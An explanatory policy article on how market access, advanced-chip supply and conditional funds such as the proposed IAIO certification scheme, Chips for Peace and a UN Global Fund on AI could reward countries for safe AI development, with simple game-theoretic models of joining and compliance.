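# Trade agreements and conditional funds as incentives for countries to develop AI safely

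## How a reward can change what a country does

Governments often reward other governments for behaving in a certain way. Aid donors attach terms to loans, and importing countries cut duties for exporters that sign labour or environmental treaties. Under this practice, known as conditionality, the recipient gets a benefit only while it meets stated terms. Researchers and policymakers have proposed using conditionality to make the development of artificial intelligence safer, above all that of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. No binding scheme of this kind appears to exist for AI safety yet, so much of the evidence on whether one would work comes from older agreements on trade, aid, the environment and nuclear technology.

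### Why countries hold back

The case for a reward starts from the fact that a country bears the burden of its own safety measures but shares the benefit with others. A country that makes its AI companies test for longer, or forbids them to build certain systems, gets slower products, loses sales and perhaps weakens its position against a rival. If its restraint lowers the chance of a disaster that would cross borders, every country benefits, including those that restrained nothing. Economists call this lower risk a public good, because no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, draws the usual conclusion that each country can free-ride on the efforts of the others, so together they invest less in safety than would suit them all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds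 that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep their own advantages. A government can stop a race to the bottom among its own companies by regulating all of them at once, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that stopping one between countries is much harder.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. President Trump replied a day later that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. The speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*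 (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported Johnson's remark and the view of Chinese experts that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. According to Fudan University, Anthropic had already argued that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, so a pause would have to bind well-resourced laboratories in several countries at once, with verification.

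The harm from free-riding depends on how individual efforts combine, and Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns. Some safety work needs contributions from many countries, such as common standards for assessing AI systems, which developers can escape by moving to a laxer country. Some is only as good as its weakest link, because one careless jurisdiction can endanger everyone, much as one gap in disease surveillance can. Some needs a single best shot, such as a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified), which everyone could then use. A reward for weakest-link work has to reach every reluctant country. For best-shot work, paying one capable country is enough, and a large state might do the work unpaid because its own share of the benefit covers the cost.

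### What a reward could buy

A reward must be tied to something a country does, in this case its choice of which AI systems to build and under what rules, where that choice changes the risk of serious harm. This can be called a safety-relevant development path. It could consist of fairly ordinary regulation, such as a licence for the largest training runs or independent testing before release, and could also include limits on some systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving current, safe applications in use.

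A country could instead favour one kind of technology over another. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, published *AI Pathways*, two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers that run to 2035. One centres on "Tool AI", powerful systems with limited agency that assist people and stay under their control. Petrini and Erkers ask whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits expected from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. The other centres on "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which societies speed up protective technologies and spread control of them widely. Nearly every expert interviewed for *AI Pathways* preferred the Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The Foresight Institute presents both scenarios as starting points for critique, not as predictions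 or endorsements.

*AI Pathways* describes national and regional "capital dividend funds", according to a passage that a reader quoted beneath the launch announcement. These funds would own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens. They would spread the gains from automation among a population, but they would not reward a government for making AI safer.

Some of these paths would work better than others as conditions for a reward. An outsider can read a licensing law and check whether the regulator enforces it. "Give priority to controllable tools" is much harder to verify, since a government could relabel almost any project. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that safety work can advance the capabilities it is supposed to control. They list monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms as fairly separable from capability,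 and research on aligning advanced systems as closely tied to it. A cautious donor would start with the separable items. D/acc also presents a political problem. Its originator, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is wary in *d/acc* (2025) of centralised control for the sake of safety, and a world body with the power to open and close markets would look a lot like that.

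### Market access, chips and money

Market access is permission to sell goods and services in another country, along with the terms attached. Under one proposal, an International AI Organization would certify countries' AI regulation, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares this to the European Union's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU market, and predicts that other states would have a strong incentive to join if the United States and China both took part.

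Advanced chips, and the AI models that run on them, are a narrower reward with fewer suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to state-of-the-art chips as a reward for joining a non-proliferation regime, and loss of access as a penalty for staying out. It predicts that once the regime existed, even states that had disliked the idea would join to keep their supply. It also predicts that the regime would encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and training methods that need less computing power. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the limits.

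Money is the most flexible reward. It could come from one donor or from a common fund such as the proposed UN Global Fund on AI, and it suits countries that have little AI to export and no plans for large data centres. However, both money and chips are hard to take back. A donor can stop the next grant but will rarely recover the last one, and chips keep working after relations between the supplier and the buyer break down. Permission to sell is easier to take back, because a country benefits from it only while it lasts.

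Whether a measure counts as a reward or a penalty depends on the starting point. Charging unsafe countries a 5% duty and safe countries nothing is a reward if the normal duty is 5%, and a penalty if the normal duty is zero. Exporters face the same gap either way, but the politics differ. A country that turns down a reward is no worse off than before, whereas a penalty can apply to countries that never agreed to anything. The cost to the country offering the incentive also differs. A successful threat never has to be carried out, while rewards cost the most when they succeed because every country qualifies.

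Donors must also decide whether to pay when a country makes a commitment or after it delivers results. A government setting up a testing institute needs money before it has results to show. Results-based finance, which pays after a measured outcome, protects donors from funding plans that are never carried out, but recipients must find the money themselves in the meantime. It is especially difficult to use for AI safety because the desired outcome is that no disaster happens, so donors would have to pay for a stand-in, such as completed inspections or enforced licences.

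Incentive deals can be bilateral or multilateral. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that the American and British AI safety institutes signed the first formal partnership of its kind in April 2024 and promised joint exercises in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its bilateral AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Bilateral deals are quicker, and the government offering the benefit can withdraw it without anyone else's agreement. A multilateral scheme covers more of the countries with weak safety practices, but several governments may have to agree before a country that breaks the terms loses any benefit.

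### When a country joins

A little algebra shows what any of these rewards has to achieve. Let C be a country's cost of complying, B the safety benefit that it gets only by joining, and R the reward. The country gains from joining if

R ≥ C − B.

B excludes any protection a country would get from other countries' restraint whether or not it signs. A small country with no frontier developers may therefore have a B close to zero, so the reward must cover its whole cost, though that may also be low. B is larger for a country whose signing leads a rival to sign, or whose own laboratories are the main danger to its people.

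Sometimes B exceeds C and no reward is needed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race toward superintelligence or pause. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on expert surveys, and varies the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the first of four resulting situations, both states fear loss of control enough to pause for their own sake, so a reward would be wasted. In the second, both prefer a mutual pause but fear pausing alone, so verification may help more than payment. In the third, the leader pauses but the laggard sees a chance to overtake, so the reward should go to the laggard. In the fourth, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. The prisoner's dilemma, in which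 each side races whatever the other does, covers only part of this fourth situation.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to that figure. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that room for a moratorium looks limited now, though they think it is growing as the perceived danger rises. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more hopeful about self-interest, but that hope also depends on the leading nations coming to understand the risks of a race.

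In this model, a reward can also work by shrinking the winner's advantage, which makes pausing stable under a wider range of conditions. A credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI with whoever comes second would shrink that advantage, and so lower C as well as raise R.

### When a country keeps its word

Joining is cheap if a country can take the reward and carry on as before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that states will sign safety agreements and continue in secret, through classified programmes or private companies. So a second condition is needed. Let g be the gain from cheating, q the chance that others detect it, w the chance that they then withdraw the reward, and V the value of the reward still to come. Compliance pays if

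q × w × V ≥ g.

Suppose V is 10, g is 4 and q is 0.6. If the givers withdraw the reward in half of the cases they detect, w is 0.5 and the expected loss from cheating is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. That is less than the gain of 4, so the country is better off cheating. If they withdraw it in eight cases out of ten, the expected loss is 4.8, which exceeds the gain. The break-even value of w is about 0.67. Better inspection can partly make up for the givers' reluctance to withdraw the reward, but in this example even certain detection fails to deter cheating if w is below 0.4.

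A reward large enough to persuade a country to join may be too small to make it comply. If C = 5 and B = 1, a reward of 4 is enough for the country to join. But if g = 4, q = 0.6 and w = 0.8, the reward V must be at least 8.3, more than twice as much, for the country to comply.

V counts only the value the recipient has yet to receive, so it can shrink over time. Suppose a fund pays the 10 units in ten yearly instalments of 1. With q at 0.6 and w at 0.8, the recipient has reason to comply at first. After two payments, V is 8 and the expected loss is 3.84, so cheating has become worthwhile while most of the money is still unpaid. Market access does not run down in this way as long as the exporter expects to keep selling there.

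### What the two conditions leave out

The arithmetic assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest country. If they do so one time in ten, an honest country also stands to lose part of the reward, so the deterrent depends on how much cheating raises the chance of being accused. In the example with w at 0.8, the extra loss from cheating falls from 4.8 to (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.8 × 10 = 4, which is only just enough to deter it.

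Timing is also missing, and it may matter more. A country that cheats collects g before the others find out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures an agreement's stability by how much the first defector raises its chance of winning the race. It also considers a case in which a short breach yields a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. In that case, hardly any trade reward would be big enough to deter cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a related result for two competing firms and think it might apply to the United States and China. When a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, a longer delay lets it build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

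The model also includes a deterrent that the second condition leaves out. If one firm breaks the pause, the other can start racing again, which raises the risk of disaster for both. If the firms are close rivals and the danger is high enough, the fear of this can keep both from racing even without a reward, but if the danger is low, they race.

Countries are not single calculating actors. A government may sign an agreement that its successor abandons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the 2023 American order that required developers to share safety information with the government and lapsed after a change of administration. The countries offering the rewards also have other interests to protect. Withdrawing market access hurts their own importers, and cutting off an ally's chips may damage a military relationship, so w can be well below what the treaty text implies.

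Some costs don't fit easily into C either. Blomquist and colleagues report that developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their own growth, and compare this with climate negotiations, where similar fears led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". A government in that position might reject a reward that more than covers its expenses because it had no part in writing the terms.

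## The case for making market access depend on certified AI safety

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for rewarding safe AI development with trade. It gives the full design of the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries' AI regulation. Trade restrictions on uncertified countries would cover AI, goods made with AI, and perhaps the supply of advanced chips. Most of the paper's twelve authors worked at universities or research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft.

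The proposal covers only civilian AI, meaning everything except systems that governments build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues expected the first serious risks to come from private companies and thought arms control would be slow. Because military systems are exempt, a country could hold a certificate while its armed forces raced to develop AI.

### How a country would earn a certificate

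Governments would first have to agree on a minimum standard. Trager and colleagues sketch one with three kinds of licence. A developer would need a licence for any model that took more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, and would have to tell its regulator about the data, hardware and training method before it started. The company would also need its own licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence as well, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The 10^24 threshold was only an example. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, and a lower threshold puts more countries' developers under the rules.

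The IAIO would then examine each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. This division is mainly meant to protect secrets, because governments with leading developers would not want foreign inspectors to learn how their best models work. A national agency can keep most of that knowledge within the country. The drawback is that other countries have to trust each government to supervise its own companies, even though it may have good commercial reasons to be lenient.

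Even so, the IAIO would need some sensitive knowledge. Setting a sensible limit on computing power, for example, requires knowing how efficient the latest algorithms are. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which shows material from national intelligence services only to a few staff who have signed nondisclosure agreements. They still expect leading states to withhold some information.

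A country with few AI companies might find it too expensive to run its own regulator. It could ask the IAIO to monitor those companies, while its courts and ministries kept the power to punish them. This would lower C, the cost of complying, for the countries that have least to gain from joining.

Finally, members would write the certificate into their own trade laws. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to sell those countries chips, models and other AI inputs. A country would need a certificate to buy these inputs but might still be refused, since governments also restrict exports for political reasons. Existing export-control groups for missile and chemical technology have a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one member from buying from another, and Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI group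 could do the same. Because members would enforce the rules through national law, the IAIO wouldn't need a treaty and could be a private body, like the one that runs the internet's domain names.

### Making enforcement a condition of membership

Trade penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, so each importer would rather let the others do the punishing. The optional, stronger version of the proposal tries to counter this by raising w, the chance that a cheat loses its reward. Under this version, a country could get a certificate only if its own law already contained the import and export bans.

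Suppose that shutting out an uncertified supplier costs a member 2, while its AI-related trade with the other members is worth 20. If enforcement is voluntary, the member saves 2 by doing nothing. If enforcement is a condition of its certificate, doing nothing still saves 2 but puts the 20 at risk. The member can't avoid enforcing on its own, because it would have to persuade the others to change the rule or overlook the breach. This reverses the situation under most agreements, where countries have to act together to enforce the rules.

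This only works if the other members are willing to withdraw a certificate from one of their own. Once the IAIO had ruled, each member's law would impose the bans automatically, so no trade minister would have to make a new, unpopular decision. But people at the IAIO would still have to make that ruling, and governments would lobby hard over who sat on its board. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Those are also the states that the other members would lose the most by shutting out.

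Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger version could also unravel. If a large market left, the remaining members would have to stop trading with it or leave too. Suppose country C exports 45 units to the departing market, 10 to country D and 40 to the other members. On exports alone, C would stay if D did, since 50 is more than 45. But if D depends heavily on the departing market and follows it out, C would have 55 units of exports going outside the group and only 40 inside, so it would leave as well. They think the departure of a few key markets might reduce the agreement to its voluntary version or end it. Starting the stronger version would also take more political will, though they point out that parts of maritime regulation already work this way.

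### The models in aviation, shipping and finance

Civil aviation is the closest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves enforcement to governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether a country's oversight meets ICAO standards. If the oversight falls short, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States, however well an individual airline behaves. The European Union and China have related rules. China, for example, accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. A country whose airlines want to fly to the biggest markets therefore has a strong reason to run a competent regulator.

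The aviation system also helps countries that fail safety audits. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the safety concern.

Trager and colleagues report that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Flying became much safer, but aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting also improved greatly, so the figures can't show how much of the gain came from the threat of losing routes. Trager and colleagues credit a whole network of national regulators, airlines, airports and industry bodies.

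Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits states but cannot punish them. Other countries, however, can detain ships from a state that falls short or refuse them entry. Ships that call at such a state's ports can also face costly inspections and delays afterwards, which gives foreign shipowners a reason to avoid the country.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. It checks whether countries have the right laws and whether those laws achieve eleven outcomes, then puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues report that 36% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022.

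That is a big change in compliance in ten years, but researchers dispute whether the task force has reduced laundering, which nobody can measure well because the people doing it hide it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and refer readers to a 2018 overview by Mark Nance for both sides. We also can't tell from the two percentages how much of the change was due to listing. Some governments may have tightened their laws because they feared the list, and others because they wanted to catch criminals or because a neighbour had already drafted a usable law. Similarly, most countries could end up holding certificates from an IAIO without any good measure of whether AI had become less dangerous.

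FATF also differs in that a country keeps its normal access to finance unless the task force lists it, whereas under the IAIO proposal a country would have no market access until it was certified. No country would be certified at the start, so the founders would need a long transition period or would have to certify one another quickly, before anyone had tested the standard.

The politics also differ. The great powers all want planes to land safely, and the nuclear powers all want to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues concede that these powers' interests in AI regulation are further apart, and that some states might use the IAIO to learn about a rival's laboratories.

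### One exporter's experience

A company in an uncertified country might make ultrasound scanners that use an AI model to mark possible tumours, and sell most of them to hospitals in certified countries. Once the rules took effect, customs officers would refuse its shipments even if it had tested the model with great care, because only its government could earn a certificate. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a foreign company can comply whatever its own government does.

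The company and other exporters now press their government for a licensing law. The government can't afford a specialist agency, so it asks the IAIO to monitor the country's few AI developers and gives its own courts the power to fine them. The country then gets its certificate. So far the scheme has worked as Trager and colleagues hope, because the threat of lost sales has given ordinary manufacturers a reason to lobby for AI safety.

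The scanners may still be blocked at the border. The company built its tumour detector by adapting a free model from a developer in another uncertified country, and the import rule covers the whole supply chain. The company must therefore rebuild the detector on a certified model and probably repeat its clinical tests. That is expensive, but it puts little pressure on the country where the original model came from, because the developer there loses no revenue when the company stops using a free model.

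The company's engineers also used an AI coding assistant to write part of the scanner's control software, and they got help with the casing from a chatbot whose name they no longer remember.

### Deciding what contains uncertified AI

Whether the coding assistant and the chatbot matter depends on how the rule defines the goods it covers. Trager and colleagues use both narrow and broad wording. In one place they would restrict "relevant AI products", which covers the tumour detector but not the casing. Elsewhere they would require "any AI involved in product development" to come from a certified country. If engineers and designers everywhere use AI, the broader rule covers almost every manufactured good.

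The narrow rule, which covers only AI models inside a product, looks enforceable, at least for large companies. A regulator can ask an importer to name those models, keep records of where they came from and hand over the files for inspection. False statements could lead to fines, and a company with valuable sales would hesitate to put those sales at risk. The broad rule, which also covers products made with AI's help, is far harder to enforce because finished code doesn't reliably show which assistant wrote it, and a metal casing doesn't show whether AI helped design it.

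Trager and colleagues look to chain-of-custody auditing, in which auditors follow a product through every owner. The Forest Stewardship Council uses it for timber because responsibly harvested wood looks the same as other wood. Trager and colleagues note that digital goods can also look the same whether or not they were produced responsibly, and that techniques exist for marking a file's origin and showing whether anyone has altered it.

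The comparison with timber is weaker than it looks, because AI is harder to trace. If a sawmill sells more certified wood than it bought, an auditor can compare the totals and see that some of the wood was probably mislabelled. This check doesn't work for AI models, since anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. Marks of origin help honest companies prove where a file came from, but a missing mark doesn't prove that nobody used AI. An engineer can type an AI system's suggestion into a new document, which won't carry the mark.

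The place where a model was trained may also be the wrong thing to trace. Trager and colleagues note that determined states can steal models, that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and that further work on a large model can transform what it can do. A thief could strip the safeguards from a certified model and sell access to it from abroad, and the model would still have come from a certified country. A certified developer could also train its own model on the answers of an uncertified one. The importing country would need a rule for each case. Planes and ships are easier to police because they physically arrive in the country and have a nationality.

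Online services don't pass through customs. If a consultant abroad writes a report with an uncertified chatbot and emails it to a client, no official handles it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and say that export-control systems would have to develop further to handle it.

A workable scheme would therefore probably cover products that contain a model and services that sell access to one, but not goods that were only designed with AI. This narrow rule gives up much of the leverage. If 3% of a country's exports contain AI, the narrow rule would put that 3% at risk, while a broad rule that included goods designed with AI might threaten nearly all of them. The narrow rule would most expose countries with sizeable AI industries and foreign customers. Their safety practices also matter most, so the loss of leverage may be tolerable, except with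 the United States and China, which have large home markets and could retaliate.

### Later proposals

The main proposals since 2023 have kept less of the trade mechanism. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the 2025 review by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, ends by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Countries would set a threshold of computing power that developers could exceed only under close supervision. Government AI safety institutes would test models during development, with access to their inner workings, and accredited private auditors could check developers' security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the country would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used.

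The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian AI, and the review considers American and Chinese membership essential. The treaty includes no trade penalty for countries that stay out. The condition in its name applies to developers, who may continue only if their models pass. The review nevertheless concludes that trade and benefit sharing are the most promising incentives, so it supports the idea behind the IAIO without including it in its own treaty. It also reports that some researchers consider any new treaty or institution unrealistic in the near future, because states are rivals and the United States, China and the EU take different approaches. These researchers would rather strengthen existing bodies.

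*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would use only exports as an incentive, by offering chips to countries that join. A separate international agency would do the monitoring. Relying on chips avoids having to trace AI through finished goods, because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, but it gives countries that need few advanced chips little reason to join.

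The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats trade as one of several ways to stop a dangerous project. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), members would respond with diplomacy and economic sanctions if they found someone working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Summary* adds restrictions on assets and, if everything else fails, narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities involved. Trager and colleagues want countries to regulate an industry that keeps growing, and losing a market may be a proportionate penalty for failing to do so. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might accept losing a great deal of trade, which helps to explain why MIRI includes stronger measures.

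*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper, raises a different doubt about trade as leverage. It considers how an agreement between NATO members and China might eventually end, with the limit on computing power rising as agreed conditions were met. It points out that a good reputation is worth more to a state if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, and that nobody knows whether they will. A threat to close markets also depends on those gains. If advanced AI let a country make most of what it now imports, it would need less foreign income and have less reason to care about a certificate.

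### Support among governments

No government appears to have adopted the import rule. The closest thing to it in recent legislation is a U.S. Senate bill that covers only exports, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. It would stop construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed certain safeguards, and would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race.

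The bill also makes what a country can buy depend on that country's own laws, but it has no international standard or independent certifier. Its conditions go well beyond safety: besides government approval of AI products before release, they include protection against job losses, stable electricity bills and union jobs at data centres. A government that took dangerous AI seriously could still fail because of its labour policy. The export ban would start as soon as the bill became law, so other countries would need safeguards that the United States had yet to pass.

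The Senate referred the bill to a committee. According to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, said he would not help hand the lead in AI to China. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar put forward a broader bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using policies such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Their summary of the bill mentions no restriction on imports.

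Trager and colleagues assumed that countries with advanced AI would set up licensing at home before they took it abroad. The United States is still debating that first step. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before Congress in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. If it passed, the United States would have a requirement that it could ask other countries to match.

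Diplomatic interest in AI safety has declined since 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that international AI meetings have shifted their focus from safety to investment, adoption and national sovereignty. It also describes signs of agreement on a more modest rule requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. That rule could serve as a first standard for certification because outsiders can easily check whether a country requires it, though it would demand much less than the three licences.

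There is little international law to build on so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the Council of Europe's AI convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, and that it places no duties specific to general-purpose models on its signatories. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the convention. South Africa had no rules within the study's scope, and had withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

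## The case for paying countries and sharing AI's benefits on safety conditions

A threat to close markets has little effect on a country that exports almost nothing made with AI. Its laws can still matter to other countries, because a careless developer or a criminal group could rent a data centre there to escape stricter rules. Supporters of benefit sharing would offer such a country something it lacks, perhaps computing power or money, and could ask for safety rules in return.

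Supporters argue that rewards would attract more countries than penalties, and that those countries would join more willingly. A minister who signs an agreement to get computing power can present it at home as a gain, while one who signs to avoid a trade ban appears to have given in to foreigners and has good reason to look for other trading partners. Goodwill also matters after the signing, because inspectors rely on local officials for records and access, and officials who resent an agreement can do the bare minimum.

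Unlike trade penalties, money and training also help governments that would like to comply but can't, for instance because they lack trained inspectors. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, found that 59% of member states, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024.

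Many governments are asking for a share of AI's benefits. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the main debate mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that governments outside China and the Western AI powers wanted more access to AI and a bigger part in writing its rules. South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Governments that worry about this might accept safety limits more readily if the limits came with access to AI.

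The obvious drawback is the price. Suppose donors offer 100 countries 10 units each for passing a licensing law. If 60 would have passed one anyway and the offer persuades another 15, the donors spend 750 units to change 15 decisions, or 50 units per decision. They could save money by paying only the reluctant countries, but then a government could earn a reward by threatening to be reckless.

### What countries could share

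*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The definition doesn't require any conditions, so a lot of benefit sharing would simply be aid.

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls to share AI's benefits. The first is economic growth in low- and middle-income countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to shape AI for itself instead of depending on foreign systems. The third is geopolitical, and it includes both cooperation on AI governance and the leading states' own interests, such as winning customers for their companies. The case for a safety condition comes from this third motive. Dennis and colleagues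 suggest that states could encourage countries to join international agreements by tying access to AI's benefits to compliance with safety protocols.

These motives can conflict, because a donor that wants safety needs to be able to withdraw the benefit, while a recipient that wants self-determination needs one that nobody can withdraw. Dennis and colleagues list coercion as a possible problem, since a powerful state could use the benefit to press a weaker one into policies against its own interests. The difference between willing and forced participation may therefore fade over time, because once a country's hospitals depend on a donated AI system, a threat to switch it off feels much like a trade penalty.

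States and companies could share three kinds of benefit:

- the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods
- access to finished systems, through applications, open-source models or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the supplier's servers
- money, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue, which could reach recipients as cash, as shares in AI companies or through a development fund

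Skills are the hardest of these benefits to take back, because engineers who have learned to train models still know how after their government breaks an agreement.

Some rewards are also worth less than they seem. Dennis and colleagues note that benefit sharing may be redundant if the market spreads AI widely anyway, and that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. If a government values a promised model at 10 but can get one worth 8 without signing anything, the reward is worth only 2. A valuable offer has to include something the country couldn't otherwise get or afford, such as scarce computing power, a large discount or the newest systems. However, suppliers have the most reason to be nervous about sharing their newest systems.

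### Proposals that attach a safety condition

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed "Chips for Peace" in 2024. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting these two commitments. Export controls on chips and cloud computing are among the tools for stopping them. A country with no frontier industry would have a reason to join and accept the rules, while a country that wanted to build frontier AI without accepting them could lose its supply of hardware.

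In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes conditions on access to advanced chips at two levels. Within a country, only companies that accept government oversight could gather enough chips for a frontier training run. They would at first have to give advance notice of such runs, and might eventually need a regulator's approval. Between countries, under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose regulation an International AI Agency had certified could get the chips.

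The agency would also promote research, access and benefit sharing, which could attract countries that need few advanced chips. The plan's fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier AI models at highly secure sites. Access to chips would also be an incentive to join this project.

By Belfield's count, the AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive nuclear good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few suppliers could therefore enforce the condition. But the plan assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield concedes that big improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would make the plan much less compelling.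 A country could then refuse the condition and manage with the chips it had.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The recipients are mainly in the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere where most people live. They would get a share of AI's economic gains, along with technology and help in building their own capacity. The framework's third pillar is the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The paper also sets out what countries would need in place to be ready.

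A non-proliferation rule is a safety condition that lets a supplier withhold a dangerous model whatever the recipient does. A certificate makes the benefit depend on the recipient's own laws, so only the certificate gives a government a reason to change them. A scheme could easily include a non-proliferation rule but no certificate.

### How the Global Fund on AI would work

The proposed Global Fund on AI is the most prominent plan to pay for AI in poorer countries. A UN advisory body recommended it in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide", and the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to propose ways to finance such work. A July 2025 UN report suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion.

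The report sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have little computing power, few specialists and usually no national strategy, while those in tier 4 build their own leading models. The fund would concentrate on tiers 0 and 1. Over two to four years, it would help a group of tier 0 countries acquire a strategy and a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. A committee of donors, recipients, UN bodies and others would guide its decisions, with advice from independent experts.

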